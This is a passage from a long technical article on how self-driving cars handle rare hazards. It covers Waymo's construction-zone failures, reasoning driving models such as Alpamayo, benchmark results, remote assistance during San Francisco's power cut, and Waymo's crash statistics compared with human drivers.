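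This calculation is far from proof, because Waymo did not give the cars' speed or the spacing of the cones, and it may not count a toppled cone as a collision. In slow traffic near a merge, a car travelling at 10 mph could pass through a 15-metre gap by luck. But if the calculation is roughly right, "failing to recognize the construction zone" means that the software detected the cones but did not recognise that together they closed the lane.

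The account of the autumn entries is no clearer. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the description to the DMV, but his link goes to Waymo's recall filing. The wording fits both explanations, as "and/or" did in June.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the cars failed to interpret and rank what they had perceived. The evidence is strong for the school buses in the recall, fairly strong for the flood and the traffic break, and mostly indirect for the closed lanes, which led to the ban.

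Waymo could settle much of this from its logs. It left the field describing the cause blank in its filings on the flood, the construction zones and the school buses, although it explained the school bus error elsewhere on the form. For the construction zones, it did not disclose which signs and cones each car had detected, the software's confidence that the lane was closed, or which other hazard the car was avoiding. It also did not say how many of the 13 entries were due to each of its two stated causes. The NTSB published details of this kind after the fatal crash in Tempe.

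## Can models that reason about a scene do better than rules?

Most drivers who see an unfamiliar arrangement of cones can work out why someone put them there. If Waymo's software detected the cones in 2026 and still steered between them, it lacked that ability. Researchers usually call this ability common sense, and they disagree about whether a car can learn it from data.

### The common-sense argument

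When a ball rolls into a street from between two parked cars, a driver brakes because a child may run out after it. An engineer could write a rule that slows the car whenever a ball enters the road. But the rule would miss a frisbee, and it would make the car brake on a motorway where a football has fallen off a lorry and no child is likely to follow. Correcting each of these errors would take another rule. People don't need such rules because they know what balls are for and how children behave.

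The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives more examples in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019). Drivers go straight over a torn paper bag but swerve round broken glass. They stop for a dog but keep driving towards a flock of pigeons because they expect the birds to fly off. They may plough through a heap of snow but steer round a snowman. A lidar would return much the same points from the snowman and the heap, so better sensing wouldn't explain why drivers treat them differently.

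After the 2007 race, the Boss team also called for a richer representation of the road. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *We Can’t Trust AI Until It Learns Some Common Sense*, argue that self-driving cars must learn to think like humans before people can rely on them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly to cases unlike their training examples. If he is right, recording more miles will not solve the problem, because there will always be rare hazards that the recordings don't include.

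Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, criticises both rules and learned models. Human drivers cross a double yellow line to give a cyclist room, but "a rules-based car would not come out of the lines", she told Duke Today (2018). She doesn't think learned probabilities solve this problem either, writing on a slide that "Probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty" (Cummings, 2024).

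Rules can do more than these examples suggest. If every car ahead slows down and steers around the same spot, a simple program can infer that something is there without detecting it. A car could also stop for every solid object, without having to tell a snowman from a heap of snow. But it would also brake for paper bags and pigeons, and other drivers might run into it. The critics' case is strongest where both driving on and stopping are dangerous, as on a freeway.

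### The reply from larger models

Supporters of learned systems reply that a model can get this knowledge from sources other than driving data. A vision-language model first learns from a huge collection of images and text, which contains many descriptions of balls, children and snowmen. Engineers can then train it on a smaller amount of driving data.

Waymo's researchers have demonstrated models that reason about a scene. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) gives examples of Google's Gemini model reasoning through rare road hazards. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke asked a model whether a car could park in a certain spot at 4pm on a Wednesday, and it answered that the car could stay for up to an hour. The model did this without rules for every combination of parking signs, which would be tedious to write.

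Demonstrations can be cherry-picked, so test results are better evidence. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops driving software, has a benchmark for reasoning about driving scenes. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on it, while NVIDIA's specialised driving model scored 0.433. Much of the knowledge needed to explain a road scene therefore seems to come from general training. This counts against the strongest form of Marcus's objection, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could drive.

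### Separate modules or one network?

In a modular system, engineers decide what each program passes to the next. In an example from Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the record for a vehicle contains its type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on. The planner receives nothing that these records leave out, as with the row of cones described earlier. But this design lets engineers check each module separately. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that his company used to work this way because it made debugging easier, but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

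An end-to-end network turns raw sensor data into a path for the car. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with systems that concentrate on individual tasks such as detection and motion prediction. During training, a program compares the network's path with the one a human driver took in the same scene, then adjusts the whole network, including the part that processes images, to reduce the difference. With enough recordings of lane closures, the network could learn to stay out of closed lanes even if nobody had labelled the cones.

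But a network can also learn to imitate drivers through shortcuts, and KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes two common ones. Drivers hold a steady speed most of the time, so a network can predict their behaviour well by copying the car's current speed. A network that does this brakes too late when something happens ahead. If the network also receives points along the planned route, it can steer towards them without interpreting the images, even when a point lies off the road.

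KE:SAI trained a network of 68 million adjustable numbers in three stages to discourage these shortcuts. The network learned first to interpret camera images, then to drive while knowing the car's speed, and finally to follow a route marked by up to three points. In the last stage, the training program hid each point 91% of the time, so in about 75% of the examples (0.91³) all three were missing and the network still had to drive from the images.

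A network trained to copy human drivers can also fail by averaging their paths. Suppose a crate lies in the road, and half the drivers in the recordings pass 2 metres to its left and half pass 2 metres to its right. If training minimises the squared distance from the drivers' paths, steering straight at the crate gives an average loss of 2² = 4. Passing 2 metres to either side gives a loss of 0 for the half who took that path and 4² = 16 for the others, who were 4 metres away. That average is 8, so the network would learn to hit the crate.

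KE:SAI avoids this with a diffusion model, which starts with a random path and adjusts it in small steps until it resembles the paths drivers took. Different random starts can produce paths that pass to the left or right of the crate, but few should run into it.

### Models that write out reasons before they plan

An end-to-end network doesn't have to produce any explanation of its path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models generate one first. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) arranges the information in a fixed order: camera images, the car's recent motion, a short written explanation, and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In symbols,

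*p*(reason, path | scene) = *p*(reason | scene) · *p*(path | scene, reason).

The model writes the explanation from the scene, then chooses a path based on both the scene and the explanation. At a four-way stop, for example, it wrote that the car should yield to a black SUV and a white pickup already in the junction, and planned a path that did so. Like KE:SAI's network, it produces the final path by diffusion, because writing out every coordinate as text would be slow and imprecise.

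NVIDIA's researchers trained and tested the model on data from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. They also prepared 700,000 video segments with explanations that linked something visible in the scene to a specific decision. Explanations in earlier collections often gave vague advice to be cautious or cited things that would not change what a driver did, such as sunny weather.

After this training, the model could still give false reasons or choose a path that contradicted its explanation, so the researchers added reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same scene, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The program compares each reward with the group's average:

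*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*.

If four answers receive rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4, the average is 3, and subtracting it from each reward gives *A* values of −1, 0, 0 and 1. Training then makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. The reward combines a score from 0 to 5 for the explanation, a point if the planned path matches the explanation, and a measure of how safe and smooth the path is and how close it is to a human driver's.

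By August 2026, the largest version of Alpamayo was Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA intends it partly to help train smaller models that can run in a car. *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (NVIDIA, 2026) introduced one of these, Alpamayo 2 Edge, on 10 November. It has 2 billion parameters and writes an explanation only when needed. On 3 December, NVIDIA (2026) described using Alpamayo to guide robots as well.

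### Waymo's fast and slow models

Waymo (2024) tried EMMA, a single end-to-end model built on Gemini. EMMA could handle some complicated situations better than a modular system, but Understanding AI reports that it was poor at spatial reasoning and expensive to run. Waymo's Dolgov said such a design makes it "very easy to get started" but is "wildly inadequate" for driving safely at scale without a person.

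Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design that followed. A fast model combines camera, lidar and radar data and reports the objects around the car. A slower vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets the camera images as a whole. Both send their results to a third network, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for a separate program to check.

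Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The fast model may find plenty of room to pass, while the slow one can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. The World Decoder has to learn how much weight to give that signal. Burning vehicles will be rare in its training data, so it may have little basis for learning this.

The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller student models to reproduce their results, a process called distillation. The student models are faster, but they may lose some of the knowledge of rare cases that made the large models useful. In August 2026, Waymo still described its system as a fast model paired with a slow one that supplies "hints". It said that vision-language models were too slow for real-time control and had too little spatial awareness on their own.

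Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. Tesla and Wayve, a British start-up, think a single large network will eventually do better because it can learn more from additional data. The designs are more alike than this dispute suggests. Understanding AI points out that Waymo trains its three networks together, adjusting all of them in response to errors in the final path, and that Wayve's diagram includes a separate safety subsystem.

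### Tests on recorded scenes

Researchers usually test these models on recordings first. The model receives camera images up to a certain moment and proposes a path, and a program compares that path with what a person did or recommended. This is called open-loop testing because the proposed path doesn't affect what happens next.

Waymo's dataset for this purpose contains 4,021 rare scenes, each recorded with eight cameras. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for such scenes. Software searched one batch of 6.4 million miles of driving for situations such as furniture in the road, a flooded street or a person directing traffic, and selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the selection and kept about 30% of it, or roughly 0.03% of the original driving.

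For each scene, trained raters chose three possible five-second paths and scored them from 0 to 10. They deducted 2 points for a serious fault, such as a near miss or a late reaction, and 1 point for a lesser one, such as unnecessary braking. At least one path in each scene had to be acceptable.

A model's score depends on how closely its path matches one of the rated paths after 3 seconds and after 5. If *s* is the rating, the score at each time is

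*s* · 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0),

where *d* is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance. The program calculates *d* separately for sideways distance and distance along the road, and uses the larger. At normal city speeds and above, the allowed sideways distance is 1 metre after 3 seconds and 1.8 metres after 5. Suppose the best path has a rating of 10, and the model is 1.2 metres to the side of it after 3 seconds but within the limits after 5. It scores 10 · 0.1^0.2, or 6.3, at the first time and 10 at the second, for an average of 8.2.

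No path scores less than 4, however bad it is. In one example, a model turned right when all three rated paths turned left, and still got 4 points. Differences between average scores can therefore look smaller than the differences in driving.

Xu and colleagues report these results for models whose developers published details:

| Model | Writes out reasoning first? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
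| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

*Alpamayo-R1* cites Poutine's success as evidence that reasoning helps in rare situations. The table gives that claim limited support. Poutine came first, but the other two reasoning models scored below UniPlan, and AutoVLA barely beat a lightweight network that doesn't use language. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that results on this test varied more among models that use language. Poutine had another advantage, because its developers used the test's scoring method as the reward in reinforcement learning. The models also differ in their training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

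*Alpamayo-R1* makes a more controlled comparison between three versions of a small model, all trained on the same scenes and tested on difficult ones. Each version proposed six paths, and its error was the distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six, averaged over about 6 seconds. The error was 0.994 metres for the version that produced only paths, 0.928 metres for the one that first named a simple manoeuvre, and 0.868 metres for the one that wrote an explanation. The total reduction was about 13%, and roughly half of it came from naming the manoeuvre.

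That is fairly good evidence that reasoning in words as an intermediate step helps. The reduction was only about 5% on more ordinary scenes, which fits the idea that reasoning is most useful in difficult situations. But the test counts only the best of six attempts, and a car can follow only one path.

Other tests measure what a model can explain. CODA-LM has 9,768 images of unusual road scenes, with 4,884 for training, 4,384 for validation and 500 for the final test, according to *RAC3* (2024). A model has to describe the important things in the scene, explain a particular region of the image, and suggest what the driver should do. A model could identify a fallen ladder and advise changing lane without being able to work out how sharply to steer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024), which introduced the test, concludes that "we are still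 far from a fully intelligent driving agent".

### Tests in which the model drives

In closed-loop simulation, a simulated car follows the model's path, and the simulator generates the view from the car's new position. If the car drifts slightly to one side, the model receives a view that its training recordings may not contain, and the car may drift further. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* explains that closed-loop simulation exposes these compounding errors, which fixed recordings miss.

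*Alpamayo-R1* tested its model in 75 difficult 20-second scenes, which NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator reconstructed from real recordings. The reasoning model left the road 35% less often than the version that produced only paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. These gains are larger than those on recorded scenes, but 75 scenes is a small sample. The simulated traffic also followed its recorded movements, so other road users did not brake or swerve in response to the car.

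NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super on 913 reconstructed scenes. It scored 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance. On recorded scenes, the two models' errors were almost identical, at 0.911 and 0.916 metres.

*Alpamayo-R1* defines the AlpaSim score as the average number of kilometres between events in which the car leaves the road or comes too close to someone. By that definition, Alpamayo 2 Super had such an event about every 1.5 kilometres. The scenes are deliberately hard, and a close encounter is not necessarily a collision, so the score does not estimate how often the model would crash on ordinary roads, but it does suggest that the model needs other safeguards.

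KE:SAI is the strongest evidence that reasoning isn't essential. Its network has no language component, uses only a front camera and was trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, but it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. The comparison isn't quite even, because KE:SAI's training data included about 7 hours of scenes prepared for AlpaSim. Even so, a small network with well-designed training can outperform a much more elaborate one.

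The result is weaker evidence about common sense, because a simulator that mostly tests whether a car stays on the road and keeps its distance rewards precise control. A car could do very well in it and still fail to recognise that a row of cones closes a lane.

### False reasons and slow answers

A vision-language model can describe something that isn't there, such as a pedestrian, then brake for it and give a convincing explanation. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," Thirumalai told Axios. A car can't undo a manoeuvre that was based on a hallucination.

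NVIDIA's reinforcement learning shows why this is difficult to correct. To check whether an explanation matches a path, a program reduces each to simple actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and compares them. If the explanation mentions a pedestrian who isn't there and the path has the car braking, the output would still pass because the two match. Another part of the reward has to catch the false explanation. It uses a larger AI model to check the explanation against a reference from the training data and the last camera frame, although that model can make mistakes too.

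The training improved the match between explanations and paths by 37% and the quality of the explanations by 45%. An AI critic also measured the improvement in quality, so part of it may reflect the biases of such critics. NVIDIA has since built a separate judge, AlpaJudge, and calibrated it against human ratings.

A matching explanation still doesn't prove that the model braked for the stated reason. Braking and a mention of a stop sign usually appear together in the training data, so the model could learn to produce both without basing one on the other. Engineers could test this by changing the explanation while keeping the images the same. If the path also stays the same, the explanation has little influence on it.

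Cummings raises a different objection in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). A language model can give different answers to the same question, and she argues that people in transport and other fields underestimate how often its answers will be wrong. Much of the variation comes from a step that picks words at random according to their probabilities. NVIDIA's example program for Alpamayo 2 Super works this way. Engineers can switch off the random step, but the model would then repeat any wrong answer whenever it got the same image, and a small change in the image could still change the answer.

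Writing an explanation also takes time. If a model needed 20 milliseconds per word, a 40-word explanation would take 0.8 seconds, and a car at 65 mph would travel 23 metres before it began to respond. NVIDIA has reduced the delay considerably with Alpamayo 2 Edge, which can go from camera images to a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds on a computer designed for cars. A car at 65 mph travels about 5 metres in that time. The delay fits within the half-second reaction time assumed in the earlier braking calculation.

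Alpamayo 2 Edge saves computing time by skipping the explanation in routine driving, so it has to detect that a situation isn't routine before it starts to reason. If it misclassifies floodwater as a wet road, for instance, it may never generate the explanation that could have corrected the mistake. Waymo's slow model reduces this risk by running alongside the fast one, but its answer may arrive after the car has had to act.

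### Can generated scenes replace rare experience?

Driving recordings contain few burning vehicles, and nobody can safely stage thousands of them in traffic. Developers increasingly generate such scenes with world models, networks that learn to predict how a scene will look as the car and everything else move. An engineer can start from a real recording and change the weather or add an obstacle. The car's software then drives through the altered scene and receives rewards for avoiding collisions.

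Waymo (2026) generates scenes from real footage of places such as Norway and Death Valley. A more efficient version of its world model can simulate longer events, such as a vehicle stopped in a lane with fast traffic around it. Its simulators produce lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo says its software drives tens of billions of miles in simulation.

Some experiments support this approach. After reinforcement learning in a simulator, Alpamayo 2 Edge drove 48.9% better in closed-loop tests than the best version without that training. *LEAD* (2025) found that adding simulator data to the training improved results on two sets of real recordings, including Waymo's rare scenes. The second result is better evidence about real roads because the test images came from real cameras, but the test was still open-loop.

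The closest thing to a result from real roads comes from comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* describes a system that takes past images and a target for how the scene should end, such as a completed lane change, and generates the images in between. The company trained a driving network in simulations that included these generated scenes and released it in openpilot 0.10. The release shows that a network trained this way can work in real cars with a human driver supervising, but not that it handles rare hazards better.

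The world models that generate scenes also learn from recordings, so they may be least accurate about the events that those recordings lack. More computing power won't necessarily fix this. If a world model generates floodwater that never slows a car down, the driving software could learn that floods are safe. Someone also has to think of an event or find an example of it before a world model can produce many variations.

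### What has reached the road

*Alpamayo-R1* reports a successful test in city traffic, with a delay of 99 milliseconds between receiving images and producing a path. The test shows that a reasoning model can run fast enough to control a car, but establishing how safely it drives would take far more miles than a demonstration covers.

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to produce a useful crash record, but that record can't show how much the vision-language model or the sensors contribute. To measure the model's effect, Waymo would have to compare the same cars with and without the model, and it has not published such a comparison.

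Having such a model is not enough to keep cars out of closed lanes. Waymo described its fast and slow design in December 2025, and four months later the first of its cars drove past the closure signs in Phoenix. The slow model may have failed to recognise that the lanes were closed. If so, a larger model or more examples of closures might help. Or it may have recognised the closures but sent its hint too late, or the World Decoder may have given the hint less weight than the risk from merging traffic. Waymo would then have to change how the car uses the hint, because the car would make the same mistake even if the slow model were better at recognising closures.

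## What should a car do when it cannot interpret a scene?

A car whose software has detected that something is wrong still needs a safe way to respond. It can slow down, keep more distance, stop, or ask a person for help. Its operator can also keep it out of the conditions that cause trouble. All of these have drawbacks, and a car that uses them too readily can become a hazard itself.

### Slowing down and keeping more distance

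Slowing down helps because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. Based on the earlier braking figures for a dry road, a car needs about 85 metres to stop from 65 mph, but only 25 metres from half that speed. The sensors also get more time to collect readings before the car reaches the hazard.

Following distance matters because the vehicle in front hides the road. At 65 mph, a car 2 seconds behind a lorry is 58 metres back. If the lorry swerves round a ladder at the last moment, the car may first detect the ladder from 58 metres away, too late to stop. A 3-second gap gives it 87 metres, which is just enough to stop.

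A high anomaly score could trigger either response, and a false alarm would usually cause only a short delay. But even moderate braking is a problem if it happens often and for no reason. NHTSA opened an inquiry into this "phantom braking" in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the inquiry, covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents. Drivers sent 1,182 complaints directly to the agency, and most of the other reports came from Tesla.

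Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead of it. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the data also coincided with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

NHTSA found no crashes or injuries, and a rough calculation suggests why. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay, which is about 13 metres for a loss of 20 mph and a delay of 1.5 seconds. At 65 mph, a driver 2 seconds behind has plenty of room, but one half a second behind would have about 1 metre left.

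Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The changes probably helped, although complaints to NHTSA had also risen and fallen with publicity. The agency did not rule out a defect when it closed the case. Drivers typically ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless car has nobody to do that.

### Stopping safely

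If slowing down doesn't resolve the uncertainty, the car can stop. Companies call the goal a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop where the car is unlikely to cause a crash or be hit. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told US senator Edward Markey in a letter that if a lorry's request for help goes unanswered, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

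A car has to interpret the roadside correctly to pull over, but it may be stopping because it can't interpret the scene. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote assistance at seven companies, notes that the companies assume a car can pull over without guidance. Stopping in the lane is easier but can be dangerous on a fast road. Waymo told Markey that it had built a tool for cars that stop in the lane next to the shoulder. A specialist can use it to prompt the car to creep off the road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

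A stopped car can also get in the way during an emergency. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer moving a Waymo car away from a shooting in Austin. He needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute to switch off the driving system and move the car to a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

### Asking a person

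After the 2007 race, Boss's team argued for human help. Urmson and colleagues counted three occasions in the final when Boss might have requested assistance, and estimated that a person could have saved it about 15 minutes, or 6% of its total time. That is more than the 11 minutes Boss spent on all its recovery routines, presumably because a person would also have prevented some unnecessary driving. The team expected human help to simplify the software too, since Boss would have needed fewer recovery routines. But they warned that a car that requested help too often would lose the benefits of autonomy.

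Remote assistance now works much as they proposed. When Waymo's software detects an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual arrangement of cones that may shift or close a lane (Waymo, 2024), it sends a question to a pool of agents. The system assigns the question to an agent trained in that type of request. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D model of what the software has detected before answering the question or suggesting a path.

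The car's software makes the final decision and can follow the advice, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Five of the other six companies also told Markey that their staff cannot drive the vehicles remotely. Tesla allows it as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

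Waymo says a remote agent's answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including thinking time. Little of that is signal delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. If the whole exchange took 5 seconds, a car at 65 mph would travel 145 metres before it got an answer. Remote assistance therefore suits a car that has stopped or is moving slowly. Waymo told Markey that it does not design these requests to help cars avoid collisions.

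None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These figures are shares of all its remote interactions, so they don't show whether its cars now receive help less often.

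### When the person is wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports no crash.

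Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars will reject dangerous advice. The criticism is fair when the advice is about what a scene means. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor readings and reject one that would hit a cyclist, but it has less basis for rejecting an answer to a question its own software could not settle. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence or a slow connection. The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the mistake.

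Asking is worthwhile only if the person is more reliable than the software and the wait is short enough. Let *e* be the probability that the software's own choice is wrong, *h* the probability that the agent's answer is wrong, *C* the harm from a mistake, and *w* the cost of waiting. The car should ask if

(*e* − *h*)*C* > *w*.

Suppose a mistake is as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and the agent 1%, the car should wait up to 90 seconds for the agent's answer. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, the limit falls to 10 seconds.

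### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask an agent to confirm that they can go, and wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) set out the timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

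The cars had mostly interpreted the signals correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The two overlap, because the software made the cars wait for an answer. By the rule above, a car that is very likely to be right about a dark signal should wait only briefly.

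Even a small excess of requests can cause long waits. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, for roughly 3,000 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. If 150 a minute kept arriving, the queue would grow by 10 a minute. After half an hour, a new request would be behind 300 others and would wait more than two minutes. Waymo has not published the real rates for that evening, but the example shows how staffing for an average day can fail. Cars usually need help at different times and for different reasons, but the power cut caused hundreds of them to need help with the same problem at once.

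Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it had apparently counted stops as cars.

The consequences were still serious. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars on at least 63 occasions, an ambulance was 40 minutes late, and Waymo cars obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that clearing such a jam may require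 moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as having a power cut. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes its product director, Chinmay Jain, as saying that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company told city officials it had also increased training for hotline staff and begun to prioritise urgent problems.

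These changes should prevent much of the queue, but they also remove a human check. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut, and a car that no longer requests confirmation has to interpret an officer's signals by itself. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet over a fault in how its cars interpreted these signals.

Waymo would not tell the city how many cars it has per remote agent, or when it would add capacity. Rivers puts the fleet at 4,488 cars in November. If the number of agents on duty had stayed at 70 since February, each would be covering about 64 cars, up from 43.

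### Narrowing the operating domain

A company can also avoid a type of scene by changing where and when its cars drive. Examples include suspending the service during the power cut and Waymo's restrictions on flood-prone roads and freeways. This doesn't require better perception, so a company can do it within hours.

Pausing the service requires someone to recognise the problem in time. Waymo did not stop taking passengers until almost six hours after the first traffic lights failed. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service in the city again on 18 November 2026, but only after several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Cars already on the road also have to be brought back. During the power cut, Waymo told them to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves.

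Shutting down a service in every storm is safer than letting its cars drive into floodwater, but it mostly hurts passengers, who can't rely on the service to get to work.

### Noticing the problem

A car can request help only if its software detects that it may have misinterpreted the scene. Boss detected trouble by checking whether it had stopped making progress. That test would miss a car that wrongly drives between two cones, because the car is still moving forward. Waymo's agents do not continuously watch the cars, so they would not normally notice the mistake either.

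In 2024, Waymo gave the example of a car requesting help with oddly placed cones. Two years later, its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's recall filings do not disclose whether any of those cars requested help first. If the software had assigned a low probability to a closure, there would have been no reason for it to send a request. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into a similar weakness in Tesla's driver-assistance system, a failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system.

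Better remote assistance cannot correct errors that the software does not flag. Suppose a fleet misinterprets 100 scenes, and its software flags 80 of them as uncertain. If remote agents answer 95% of those correctly, they prevent 76 mistakes and leave 24. Even perfect agents would leave the 20 unflagged mistakes.

Engineers could make the software request help from remote agents more readily. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026, so one extra request every 100 miles would add 40,000 a week, or about 240 an hour. At 30 seconds each, these requests would keep only two agents busy. The extra staff would cost little on an ordinary day, but requests would still pile up during a power cut, and on a freeway many answers would come too late.

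Software can also look for signs of trouble that do not depend on its confidence about a particular object. A lane may be closed if it is empty while the next one is full, or if it has cones along both sides. Waymo's June update, which slows a car that may already be in a construction zone, works on a similar principle. But engineers have to think of each sign in advance, which is difficult for hazards nobody has anticipated.

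## How can anyone show that a car is ready for rare hazards?

The cars in the last two DARPA finals failed about once every 100 miles. McBride and colleagues, who built the Ford-led truck, worked this out from the number of finishers. Let α be the average number of failures per mile, and divide a drive of *x* miles into *n* short stretches. The chance of failing on any one stretch is about α*x*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − α*x*/*n*)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

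*P* = e^(−α*x*).

In 2005, 5 of the 23 finalists completed the 132-mile course. Setting *P* to 5/23 gives an α of 0.012. In 2007, 6 of the 11 finalists completed about 60 miles, which gives an α of 0.010. Both values match a guess the team made before the 2005 race, based on its own long test runs.

The close agreement is partly luck, because the samples are tiny. Counting only the three cars that finished without human help would double the 2007 rate to 0.022. Still, the estimate gives a rough idea of how far the cars were from matching human drivers. American drivers at the time went about 1.1 million miles between injuries and 69 million between deaths. McBride and colleagues concluded that people were about 10,000 times better at avoiding minor accidents and perhaps a million times better at avoiding fatal ones. That overstates the gap, because a truck could fail the race without hurting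 anyone, for example by waiting too long at a kerb that wasn't there.

The formula also assumes that failures are random and independent. McBride and colleagues point out that it would not work for a car that drove flawlessly but failed whenever a train passed. Rare hazards cause the same problem, because a car may drive for months without trouble and then fail every time it meets a particular kind of road closure.

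### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

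Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This correction is reasonable, but it affects the result a good deal. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo does not correct the other two rows. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

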